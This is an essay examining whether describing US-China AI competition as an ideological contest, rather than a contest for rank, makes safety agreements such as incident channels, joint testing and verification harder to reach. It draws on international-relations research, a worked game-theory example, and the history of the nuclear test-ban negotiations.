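# Does describing AI rivalry as ideological make safety agreements between rivals harder to reach?

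## The question and the terms it needs

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and people describe their competition in two main ways. Some see an ideological contest between a liberal democracy and a one-party communist state, in which one system must prevail. Others see a contest for rank, in which each country wants more power and influence than the other, whatever their political systems. Both governments also face dangers from AI that neither can prevent alone, such as criminal misuse and models that act in ways their developers did not intend. These dangers give them a reason to make safety agreements, which are arrangements between rivals to reduce a shared danger without ending their competition. It is an open question whether describing the competition as ideological makes such agreements harder to reach than describing it as a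 contest for rank.

In autumn 2026, the United States and China cooperated on AI while competing over it. In late September, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, a standing line for one government to warn the other of a dangerous event. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had told journalists that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins," as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The day after the White House announced the channel, he said that he would "rather not integrate" with China on the technology, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, also accepted that the two countries compete, but he wanted "a race of catching up with one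 another, not a wrestle" with a winner and a loser, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

So an American president who described AI as a race with a single winner still agreed to a safety measure with China. The measure is limited, though. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A president who described the contest differently might have got more, or perhaps nothing beyond a basic channel was ever possible. One case cannot settle that, and comparing it with others requires defining some terms.

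### What rivals contest

Political scientists use *rivalry* for a particular kind of competition. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2008) calls two states strategic rivals when their decision-makers have singled each other out as competitors and as enemies who pose an actual or potential military threat. Two states must meet both conditions to be rivals. France and Germany compete for leadership in the European Union, but they are not rivals because neither now regards the other as a threat to its security. Israeli leaders may fear attacks from Lebanese soil without seeing the Lebanese state as a competitor. The United States and the Soviet Union met both conditions during the Cold War.

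Rivals in this sense can still cooperate. Colaresi and colleagues list periods of cooperation as a feature shared by the rivalries they describe, and Greece and Turkey have been rivals while allied in NATO. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, defines rivalry more narrowly. He requires repeated military clashes or threats of them, and he says rivals want above all to undermine each other's capacity to compete. Someone who accepts that account will expect little from safety agreements, however the rivals describe their contest, and Echevarria accordingly recommends that the United States contain China and its other rivals.

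Rivalries differ in what the rivals want. A *spatial rivalry* concerns who controls a territory. Peru and Ecuador, for example, inherited an unclear border from the colonial era that left access to the Amazon basin in dispute. They fought in 1941 and 1995, and by 1999 they had negotiated a compromise that gave Peru the boundary it wanted and Ecuador access to the Amazon.

A *positional rivalry* concerns rank and influence in a region or the world. Britain and France were positional rivals in the nineteenth century, when each tried to enlarge its colonies and spheres of influence at the other's expense. Dreyer (2008), in *The Dynamics of International Rivalry*, notes that this rivalry subsided without either country using force against the other, and that the two were aligned as the First World War approached.

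An *ideological rivalry* concerns which political or economic system is right and should prevail. Colaresi and colleagues build their analysis mainly on territory and status, while Dreyer gives ideology and ethnic and religious identity equal standing with those two. In his example from nineteenth-century Central America, conservative governments wanted centralised authoritarian rule and a privileged Catholic Church, liberal governments wanted limited representative democracy, free trade and a separation of church and state, and each camp opposed the other's governments across the region. Dreyer also notes that an ideological dispute may end when a hostile government falls and one with compatible beliefs replaces it. A border dispute continues after such a change because the new government inherits the old claim, and a competition for status continues because the country is as powerful as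 before.

Many rivalries mix these types. China and Vietnam fell out in 1973 over islands in the South China Sea and over their land border. By 1977 Chinese leaders saw Vietnam's presence in Cambodia and its alignment with the Soviet Union as a threat to China's regional interests, and in 1978 they began to protest Vietnam's treatment of its ethnic Chinese minority. The two countries went to war in 1979. Echevarria thinks territory and status are often intertwined in this way, and he gives Taiwan as an example because Beijing could gain both by seizing it. He ranks ideology as a distant third cause of conflict, because motives of territory or status often lie behind it. If he is right, rivals could talk very differently about political systems while their underlying dispute stayed the same.

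### Type, distance and frame

In everyday talk about "ideological rivalry", people don't distinguish between the type of rivalry, the leaders' beliefs and the words the leaders use. *Ideological distance* is how far apart the political beliefs of two states' leaders are, whatever they say in public. A *frame* is the way leaders, companies or commentators describe what a rivalry is about.

States can be very hostile to each other even when the ideological distance between them is small. China and Vietnam were both ruled by communist parties when they went to war. Hostility can also fade while the distance remains large. Echevarria dates the US-China rivalry from 1949 to 1972 and again from 1996 to the present. The Communist Party also governed China between those periods, although its leaders' economic beliefs moved a long way towards the market during that time.

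The frame can differ from both type and distance. During his September visit, Xi said that the two countries have different social systems and development paths, then spoke of the hopes their peoples share, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). He acknowledged the distance without making it the subject of the quarrel. Frames also vary between speakers in the same country. In June 2026, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry rejected the idea of an AI field "dominated by contest and rivalry," according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Three months later, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would never allow any country to achieve dominance in AI, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao is not a ministry official, but his description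 is plainly positional, unlike the ministry's.

Rivals also don't need a common frame to agree. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI), while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both texts.

Most research on rivalry measures type or distance, whereas the question about AI concerns the frame, so the findings do not necessarily apply. Suppose that states in ideological rivalries do sign fewer agreements. The reason might be that each government really wants the other's system to fail, in which case it would make no difference if politicians stopped saying so. Or the language might be part of the reason. A government that hears itself denounced as illegitimate may conclude that the speaker wants it gone, and voters who have heard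 the same speeches may see any deal with it as a betrayal. Advice to drop ideological language makes sense only if the language itself makes agreements harder to reach.

The data make this hard to untangle. For 173 pairs of rivals between 1816 and 2000, Dreyer recorded which issues were in dispute and in which years, based on the perceptions and declarations of state leaders. Colaresi and colleagues identify rivals from what decision-makers perceived, but, as Kavalski's review of *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* observes, they never expected to have direct access to those perceptions. Researchers have to infer them from the historical record, in which speeches are prominent. A government that talks loudly about its rival's system is therefore more likely to appear in the data as a party to an ideological conflict, so the measure of a rivalry's type partly reflects how governments frame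 it.

### Three kinds of safety agreement

Possible AI agreements between rivals differ in what a state must reveal and what it must accept without verification.

*Verification* means checking that the other side is doing what it agreed to do. It requires a promise specific enough to break, such as a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and evidence that would reveal a breach. The inspected state has to provide that evidence. For AI, this might include where its large data centres are, how many chips they hold and what the chips are computing, all of which would also interest a rival's military planners. With this evidence, the inspecting state needs little faith in the other government's honesty, though it must still trust its own instruments and its belief that they have not missed an undeclared site.

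*Joint testing* means examining AI models for dangerous behaviour together, or by shared methods. If one side runs trials on the other's models, it learns what those models can do and where they fail, which is close to what a spy would want. Comparing only methods reveals less, but a careful test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon still shows what the test's designers know about making that weapon. Each side must also trust that the other has run the tests it reports and has not held back its most capable model. By November 2026 the American and Chinese governments were planning to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, which is a comparison of methods, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

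An *incident channel* is easy to set up and doesn't require governments to open their laboratories, but it is hard to use. A government must quickly admit to its rival that something has gone wrong, perhaps with a system whose existence it had kept secret, and trust the rival not to exploit the weakness. The rival must decide whether the warning is true and complete or a cover for an attack. Because a channel can exist for years without carrying a serious message, announcing one is weak evidence that the rivals will cooperate in a serious incident.

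A frame may well affect some of these agreements more than others. If a leader says that the other government lies because of the kind of government it is, that undercuts incident warnings, which depend on that government's word, more than inspections, which do not. A leader who says that the other government has no right to exist gives it a reason to keep foreign inspectors out. These are conjectures, but they are a reason to ask how much any past agreement demanded, as well as whether the rivals signed it.

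### Four questions for every case

A past rivalry is useful as evidence to the extent that a historian can answer four questions about it.

1. How did leaders describe the rivalry? The words that matter most are those of the people who had to negotiate an agreement and defend it at home.
2. What were the rivals contesting: territory, rank, the merits of a system, or some mixture?
3. What did they agree, and did it last?
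4. Which came first, the change of language or the wish for a deal?

The most informative comparisons are those in which the description changed but the thing in dispute did not, ideally between the same two states. Even then, the value of the other answers depends on the last question. Gentle language and agreements may appear together because a leader who already wants an agreement, perhaps after a frightening crisis or because the arms budget is a strain, softens his language to reassure the other side and prepare his own legislature. In that case, a leader who used the same language without wanting a deal would gain nothing from it. Similarly, a leader who does not want an agreement can use ideological language to justify refusing one, and the language will then seem to have prevented an agreement he would have refused anyway.

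It is hard to tell whether milder language helped bring about the 2026 incident channel. In May, four months before the two governments agreed on the channel, the White House adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe the relationship, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). The milder language may have made the agreement easier to reach, but the order of events fits equally well with both leaders already wanting calmer relations by May, perhaps for the sake of trade, and that leading to both the phrase and the channel. Trump also still spoke about AI in September as if he were in a race.

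Some cases allow a firmer judgement about whether language affects agreement. If a government's language changed for reasons unconnected with any negotiation, such as a new leader's different convictions, and an agreement followed, the change in language deserves some of the credit. If private papers show ministers deciding to negotiate while their speeches were still hostile, the wish to negotiate came before any change in language. An agreement that rivals reached while still denouncing each other's systems is evidence against the idea that ideological framing is a barrier, at least to agreements that demand no more than that one did. Causation may also run in both directions. A leader may adopt harsh language because he has no interest in a deal, then find some years later, when he wants one, that his voters and legislators still believe what he told them.

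## What international relations research predicts

Political scientists disagree about how much the beliefs of rival governments matter. Mark Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by a foreign government the further its political beliefs are from their own, so the United States and China would face an obstacle to agreement on AI that two equally powerful democracies would not. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, expect strong rivals to fear each other and bargain in much the same way whatever they believe. They would see ideological talk as a by-product of US-Chinese competition and expect toning it down to change little.

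### How ideological distance makes leaders feel threatened

Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by rivals whose beliefs are further from their own, because they expect conflict, fear that the rival's success will spread to their own country, and misread each other's signals. He set out this theory in a 2005 book on the great powers since 1789. *Political Worldviews in International Relations* (2022), a chapter that draws on the book, applies it to cases from the 1920s onwards.

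Leaders can still expect conflict with a country while cooperating with it. Germany and Soviet Russia cooperated in the early 1920s, when both were at odds with Britain and France. Lenin accepted this while their aims matched, but predicted that afterwards the Germans would become "our most ferocious and greatest enemies." His government tried to export communist revolution to Germany, although it had strong material reasons to stay on good terms. Leaders who expect a conflict can help bring it about, since a government that catches its partner encouraging revolutionaries has good reason to treat it as an enemy.

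Governments can fear that a rival's success will spread, however strong or weak the rival is. In the 2000s, liberal "colour revolutions" brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Vladislav Surkov, a senior adviser to President Vladimir Putin, called the spread of such changes to Russia a "very real threat." None of the three countries could match Russia militarily, so their power cannot explain the alarm. Russian leaders may also have minded losing influence over their neighbours, which is a positional concern. Haas expects the fear of spread to be strongest in governments that are weak at home.

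In one example of misread signals, Britain tried to warn Stalin in 1941 that Germany was about to attack the Soviet Union. Stalin and his associates thought Britain was trying to drag their country into the war. Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, told the British foreign secretary that Moscow would not understand the warnings and would resent them. Germany invaded that June. This case is worrying for anyone designing an incident channel, because a true and urgent message made its recipient more suspicious of the sender. Ideology is not the only explanation, since Britain was already fighting Germany and stood to gain if the Soviet Union joined in. Even a Soviet leader who shared British beliefs might have suspected a trick.

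Each of these examples can also be explained by power or interest. The alliance debates of the 1930s are harder to explain that way, because politicians who faced the same German army disagreed about whether to ally with the Soviet Union. Most British and French conservatives refused an alliance because they saw communism as a greater danger than Nazism. Most socialists saw Nazism as the greater danger and pressed for the alliance. In April 1939, a month after German troops had marched into Czechoslovakia, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that he was "deeply suspicious" of Russia and doubted that it shared Britain's aims.

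There is good evidence that beliefs mattered, but it concerns the ideological distance between rivals, not the effect of describing their rivalry as ideological. Chamberlain expressed his suspicion in a private letter, and he would presumably have felt it even if he had never criticised communism in public. An alliance is also a much larger commitment than a safety agreement, since allies promise to fight for each other. When the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, told President Truman in late 1945 that the two countries' ideologies were too different, he was ruling out a "long term program of cooperation." Someone could accept Haas's theory and still expect ideological rivals to agree on a narrow measure that serves them both.

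### When ideological enemies cooperate

Haas has since studied the cases that look awkward for his theory, in which ideological enemies joined forces. In *Frenemies*, he argues that a shared military threat pushes such states together while their beliefs pull them apart, and that each has prevailed at critical moments. His earlier article, *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), names two conditions that help to decide which prevails. They are regime vulnerability, meaning how easily ideological change at home could unseat a government, and the nature of the ideological differences. The 1930s show why those differences need careful description. Conservatives and socialists both disliked aspects of Soviet rule, but they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union or Nazi Germany was further from their own beliefs, and that comparison determined whom they would accept as a partner.

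Even when such states do align, they may do so slowly. The United States and China began to draw together against the Soviet Union in 1972, but Haas dates their alliance to the end of that decade.

Applying these conditions to AI takes some guesswork because the shared danger is not a state. A criminal who uses a model to design a weapon belongs to neither camp, and no faction in Washington or Beijing would prefer his success to the other government's. AI accidents and misuse should therefore divide ideological rivals less than Nazi Germany divided the British. But governments fear a possible accident less than an army on the border, so they are under less pressure to cooperate.

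Governments with a vulnerable hold on power may find inspections especially hard to accept. Aaron Friedberg, an American scholar of China, wrote in 2012 that Chinese leaders believed the United States wanted to block China's rise and undermine one-party rule.

Leaders can also want a safety agreement because they expect an ideological struggle to continue. In 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, declared that the struggle between capitalism and socialism would go on, and that his country would try to keep it free of war and of an uncontrolled arms race. During détente his government signed SALT I, which limited strategic nuclear weapons, and an agreement on preventing nuclear war. *Political Worldviews in International Relations* still counts détente as support for Haas's theory, because the two sides meant different things by it. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger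 hoped that regular negotiation would teach both countries restraint, while Soviet leaders wanted to carry on the contest at lower cost and risk. On this account, ideology helped to wreck the wider relationship but did not stop the two governments from signing the agreements, even though one of them described the contest in openly ideological terms.

### What the rivalry datasets show

Haas works from case histories. Other researchers have looked for patterns across lists of rivalries they compiled, and their results depend on which pairs of states they count. Some count only pairs that clash often, such as Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz, who require at least six militarised disputes over at least twenty years. That rule leaves out nineteenth-century Britain and France, along with other rivals that kept their competition peaceful, and those are the pairs most likely to offer lessons about safety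 agreements.

Dreyer's 173 rivalries avoid this problem because they come from a list that William Thompson based on leaders' perceptions rather than a count of clashes. The table below gives the share of these rivalries with each kind of dispute, followed by Dreyer's estimates of two annual risks, first without the dispute and then with it.

| Dispute over | Share of rivalries | Risk that both sides display or use force | Risk that a side backs the other's domestic opponents |
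|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 65.1% | 10% → 20% | 11% → 1% |
| Rank | 43.6% | 13% → 19% | 6% → 1% |
| Ideology | 20.9% | 14% → 43% | 2% → 35% |
| Identity | 20.0% | 14% → 29% | 2% → 29% |

Ideology appears in only about a fifth of rivalries, but it is associated with the largest increase in both risks. An ideological dispute adds 29 percentage points to the yearly chance of an armed confrontation, compared with six for a dispute over rank. These estimates control for shared borders, alliances, democracy and relative power. They leave most of the variation in armed conflict unexplained, so they are a poor guide to any single pair of states.

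Governments have some historical grounds for suspecting that ideological rivals want to overthrow them. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, supported rebels in Angola and Mozambique, partly to stop the spread of communism. More polite speeches from a rival would therefore not eliminate the suspicion.

Rivals rarely dispute ideology alone, so its separate effect is hard to isolate. Only 17 of the rivalries concerned ideology or identity but not territory or rank. Dreyer classes the US-Soviet rivalry as being about both rank and ideology. Of the eleven rivalries he groups under the United States, 82 per cent involved rank and 36 per cent involved ideology. The risk of armed confrontation also rises with the number of kinds of dispute, and is about 41 percentage points higher when rivals have three kinds than when they have one.

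Hostility can also come before ideological disputes. Dreyer argues that once leaders regard another state as an enemy, they begin to object to things they had previously ignored. In his data, ideological disputes were present in 14.5 per cent of rivalries at the start, and in 20.9 per cent when the rivals had the most to quarrel about. Some of the link between ideology and conflict may therefore arise because states that are already hostile discover ideological differences. Researchers also disagree about whether ideology deserves its own category of rivalry. *Analyzing Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (2022), which extends the list of rivalries to 2020, sorts them into positional, spatial and "interventionary" ones. In interventionary rivalries, which are most common in sub-Saharan Africa, states try to influence who governs a neighbouring country and how that government treats members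 of their own ethnic group.

Rivalries often end without either side's defeat. Echevarria, in *Strategic Rivalries* (2026), summarises a study of 139 rivalries since 1815 by Karen Rasler and colleagues. In 76 of them (55 per cent), the competition ended peacefully and both states could still compete. In 62 (45 per cent), one side lost that capacity, usually through military defeat or political or economic collapse, but in about 15 cases by conceding the other's superiority to avoid war. (These subtotals add up to 138, not 139.) Echevarria infers that the rivalry between the United States and China is nearly as likely as not to end with one of them unable to compete. He recommends that the United States close off China's options in advance, including in technology. But his percentages pool very different rivals across two centuries, and he does not separate ideological pairs from the rest.

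None of these measures records whether rivals reached a safety agreement, and a high risk of conflict is weak evidence that they didn't. The United States and the Soviet Union count as ideological rivals in Dreyer's data, yet they signed more than one arms agreement. Rivals who expect to clash can even have more reason to want such agreements, since rules could keep a clash small. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and foreign policy, that looked beyond the US-Russian experience, arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones.

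The datasets also do not separate framing from other factors, so researchers cannot use them to compare pairs of governments that talked about their deep differences with pairs that kept quiet about them. Judging whether describing AI rivalry in different terms would make safety agreements easier to reach would require that comparison.

### How realists explain failed agreements

Realists offer an explanation that does not depend on ideology. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best known, wrote that "considerations of power dominate considerations of ideology." The underlying problem is that no authority above states can enforce their promises. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis starts from the point that this creates difficulties even for states satisfied with what they have. If one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour becomes less secure and arms in turn, even if neither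 wants anything the other has.

A realist can explain ideological language in the same way. When a rival grows stronger, leaders feel threatened and may denounce its political system to win public support for higher spending and harder choices. If this explanation is right, a study that found fewer agreements in years of harsh language would have found two effects of the rival's growing power.

Power alone does not explain whom states fear. *Political Worldviews in International Relations* points out that western European governments after 1945 feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, even though the troops stationed in their countries were American. American leaders today worry more about North Korea than about Britain or France, which are far stronger and also have nuclear weapons. A realist might answer that alliances and interests account for this, but that explanation no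 longer relies on power alone. The examples are still consistent with a weaker realist claim, that ideology helps to decide who becomes a rival but matters less once two rivals bargain. Two realist ideas about bargaining support that claim.

**Relative gains.** Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states care about relative gains as well as cheating. Even if nobody would cheat, a state may refuse an agreement that would benefit it because it expects its rival to benefit more. Grieco was replying to Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other liberal theorists of the 1980s, who he said had misunderstood realism. They were more hopeful about cooperation, arguing that states mainly fear being cheated and that repeated dealings and international institutions can reduce this fear.

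How much states care about relative gains, meaning whether a partner gains more than they do, depends on the circumstances. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Snidal had argued that the concern weakens when many states are involved, because losing ground to one of them matters less. Powell had linked it to whether a state could turn its extra gain into a military threat. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons to care about relative gains. By Snidal's or Powell's reasoning, AI looks like a hard case for cooperation, since two countries lead the field and the technology has obvious military uses.

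**The security risk of inspections.** States sign few arms agreements, even though inspections should in principle solve the problem of cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore need to give enough access to show whether a rival is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state may prefer to exploit what it learns rather than keep to the deal. When no level of access meets both conditions, the two states cannot make an agreement that relies on inspection.

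Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. In exchange for restraint, the watching state offers a better settlement of the issues in dispute. If the state that might arm admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the state would gain from having the new weapons, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, k is the cost of that effort, and δ measures how much the state values the future. The left side is what the state risks by cheating. S is the benefit that the deal creates and that the watching state can withdraw, and τ is the chance that the watching state's own spies and satellites detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. Inspections raise τ, which makes a deal easier. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military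 value, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's history of the interwar years shows how an agreement can fail because of a disagreement between states that are not ideologically hostile to each other. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which foreign spies could easily see. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspections partly because France, a fellow democracy, would have discovered how weak British defences were and doubted Britain's promise to protect it. During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side check the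 other without entering its territory.

Their third setting is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, where hostility to the regime made the trade-off much worse. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons also protected Saddam, so thorough weapons inspections would have exposed his security arrangements. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Dreyer finds that ideological rivals often support each other's opponents, which makes it dangerous to let such a rival in. In Iraq, though, the danger came from the covert campaign, and softer language from Washington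 would not have helped while that campaign continued.

Differences between political systems can also obstruct verification for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a secretive state more than an open one, because the open state's press has already published much of what an inspector would see. If China resisted inspections of its data centres more strongly than the United States did, an American commentator might blame communist ideology or bad faith, when part of the reason was that China had more undisclosed information to protect.

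### When better offers make things worse

Research on sacred values suggests that when an agreement benefits one rival more, compensating the other with material benefits such as money, trade or access to technology can backfire. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for material goods, as most parents would refuse to sell a child. In experiments reported in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues offered Israelis and Palestinians hypothetical peace deals that required compromise on issues many of them held sacred. Adding material benefits to a deal increased violent opposition to it among people who held the issue sacred. Opposition fell when the other side instead made a symbolic concession on one of its own sacred values.

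Some of the same researchers later found a similar reaction among a minority of Iranians to economic incentives for giving up nuclear energy, so a technology can evidently take on this kind of moral importance. An ideological frame might do the same for leadership in AI by presenting it as a duty to a free society's principles or to a nation's history. Some voters would then see an offer to ease export controls on chips in exchange for inspections as a bribe, and a larger offer as a larger bribe. However, these experiments measured the attitudes of ordinary people, and officials who negotiate in private may be more willing to trade. Whether the finding applies to an AI agreement would depend on how much the negotiators fear a public backlash.

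### A worked example

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps separate the effects of distrust from those of concern for rank. Two rivals sign a safety agreement, and each then decides whether to comply. If both comply, each receives 4. If only one complies, it receives 0 and the other receives 3. If both cheat, each receives 2, the same as with no agreement.

Suppose a government believes its rival will comply with probability p. Complying yields 4 if the rival complies and nothing if it does not, so it is worth 4p on average. Cheating yields 3 if the rival complies and 2 if it does not, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival complying will cheat, even though both governments would be better off if both complied.

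Suppose verification catches cheating early, so that the cheated state receives 1 instead of 0. The expected value of complying is then 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and complying is worthwhile when p is at least 1/2. The government that was 60 per cent confident in its rival will now comply. Verification changes its decision by reducing the loss from misplaced trust, without making the rival any more honest.

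A government that cares about relative gains also minds how well its rival does. To represent this, subtract w times the rival's payoff from the government's own, where w is a number between 0 and 1. Mutual compliance is then worth 4 − 4w, and complying with a rival that cheats is worth −3w. Cheating on a rival that complies is still worth 3, because that rival receives nothing, and mutual cheating is worth 2 − 2w. Without verification, complying pays when

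p ≥ (2 + w) / (3(1 − w))

With verification, the same calculation gives (1 + w) / (2(1 − w)). The table shows how much trust each government needs.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (w) | Trust needed without verification | Trust needed with verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | impossible | 1.00 |

At w = 0, a government without verification complies if it is confident enough that its rival will. At w = 0.25, it complies only if it is certain that its rival will. Above 0.25, it prefers to cheat whatever its rival does, because cheating leaves the rival worse off, a situation economists call a Prisoner's Dilemma.

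An ideological frame seems most likely to lower p, because it presents the rival as a government that lies or that must eventually turn hostile. Suppose a government's p starts at 0.7 and it complies. After some years of speeches about the rival's dishonesty, p falls to 0.55, and the government would now cheat unless the agreement included verification. An incident channel has no verification to make up for the lost trust.

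A positional frame, which presents AI as a race for first place, seems more likely to raise w. If w rises from 0 to 0.3 while trust stays at 0.7, the government cheats even with verification, because cooperation then requires trust of 0.93. Much stricter verification could help by also removing the gains from cheating, but it would expose more secrets, and a government with a high w counts every secret its rival learns as a further loss.

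Verification also doesn't fix an agreement that favours one side. Suppose inspections make cheating impossible, but the deal gives one government 4 and its rival 6. The first government refuses if w is above 0.5, even though the deal would double what it gets without one. It would need a more balanced deal.

The two frames may overlap in practice. In Haas's account, some leaders fear that a rival's success will inspire their opponents at home. These leaders also lose when the rival does well, so an ideological frame can raise w as well as lower p. In that case, verification would solve only part of the problem, and ideological language would be more damaging than the other frame.

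## Scientists' back-channels and the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1988

For three decades the United States and the Soviet Union argued about how to check that neither was secretly testing nuclear weapons. Scientists from both countries also discussed the problem through back-channels, outside the official negotiations. The technical question stayed much the same while successive leaders described the rivalry in different ways, so this history gives some idea of what a change of language can achieve.

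Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), and public fear of the fallout led to calls for a ban. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from far away by collecting radioactive debris from the air, but an underground test is harder to identify because its tremor can look like a small earthquake. The American government therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government maintained that instruments outside its borders were enough, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. It also suspected that the inspectors would be spies. This dispute is an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

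### Pugwash and its critics

In July 1957, scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, Canada. They were answering an appeal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had joined Albert Einstein and others in calling for an end to the arms race. Cyrus Eaton, an American railway and steel magnate, paid for the meeting and lent his estate. The group took the village's name, and its later conferences were among the few places where scientists from the Soviet and Western blocs could discuss nuclear weapons in private.

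The Soviet Communist Party closely controlled its delegates. In Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection of archival studies, the historian Fabian Lüscher shows that the party's Central Committee approved all four members of the first Soviet delegation. One of them, officially a translator, reported to the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions. The party wanted them to press for an immediate end to testing and to bring up Sputnik, the satellite whose launch the previous autumn had shown the reach of Soviet rockets.

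Information flowed both ways despite party control. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, had to convince the party that he had conceded nothing and his Western colleagues that he had influence in Moscow. In 1959 he passed the Soviet leadership a paper by Leo Szilard, an American physicist who thought that the threat of mutual destruction could keep the peace. Topchiev called the idea cynical and advised against printing the paper in the Soviet press, because the editors would have had to attack it, which would have harmed relations with Szilard.

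American participants faced suspicion at home. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report on the conferences. Dodd regarded them as "communist conclaves" where Soviet delegates outwitted naive Americans. Eaton had made such charges easier by accepting the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize the year before. Meanwhile, some people on the European left suspected the American government of manipulating the group.

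Paul Rubinson, another historian in Kraft and Sachse's collection, finds that Dodd's report did little harm at first. President John F. Kennedy chose Jerome Wiesner, a Pugwash veteran, as his science adviser. After the group's 1960 Moscow conference, Wiesner had told the State Department that the Soviet side was willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. President Lyndon Johnson was more cautious. Kennedy had sent a greeting to a Pugwash conference, but in 1964 Johnson's national security adviser refused to arrange one after a State Department official mentioned criticism in Congress and the coming election. Johnson said that Dodd could destroy him by calling him soft on communism.

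Charges like Dodd's did the most damage when the president feared them, as Johnson did and Kennedy apparently did not. Today's dialogues between American and Chinese AI scientists may be vulnerable in the same way. Johnson's administration had other reasons to keep its distance. Pugwash participants were becoming more critical of American policy on NATO and Vietnam, and Johnson disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists.

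### What the experts could settle

The scientists' most productive meeting was official. President Dwight Eisenhower insisted that experts agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first dismissed the condition as a delaying tactic, then accepted it in May 1958. That summer, experts from four communist and four Western countries held 30 sessions in Geneva, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

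The experts had to estimate how well instruments could detect underground tests by extrapolating from the seismic records of a single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) They agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Even with this network, unexplained tremors might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspections a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when an inspection was necessary.

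The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Official negotiations began on 31 October, and the three powers stopped testing for almost three years.

The scientific agreement soon broke down. American seismologists concluded from new underground tests in October 1958 that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. When scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, they disagreed about the quality of the instruments, which readings to include and how to calculate an explosion's magnitude. The American scientists related seismic magnitude, M, to yield in kilotons, Y, by

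M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviet scientists excluded some of the data, recalculated other values and preferred

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

| Yield (kilotons) | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 |

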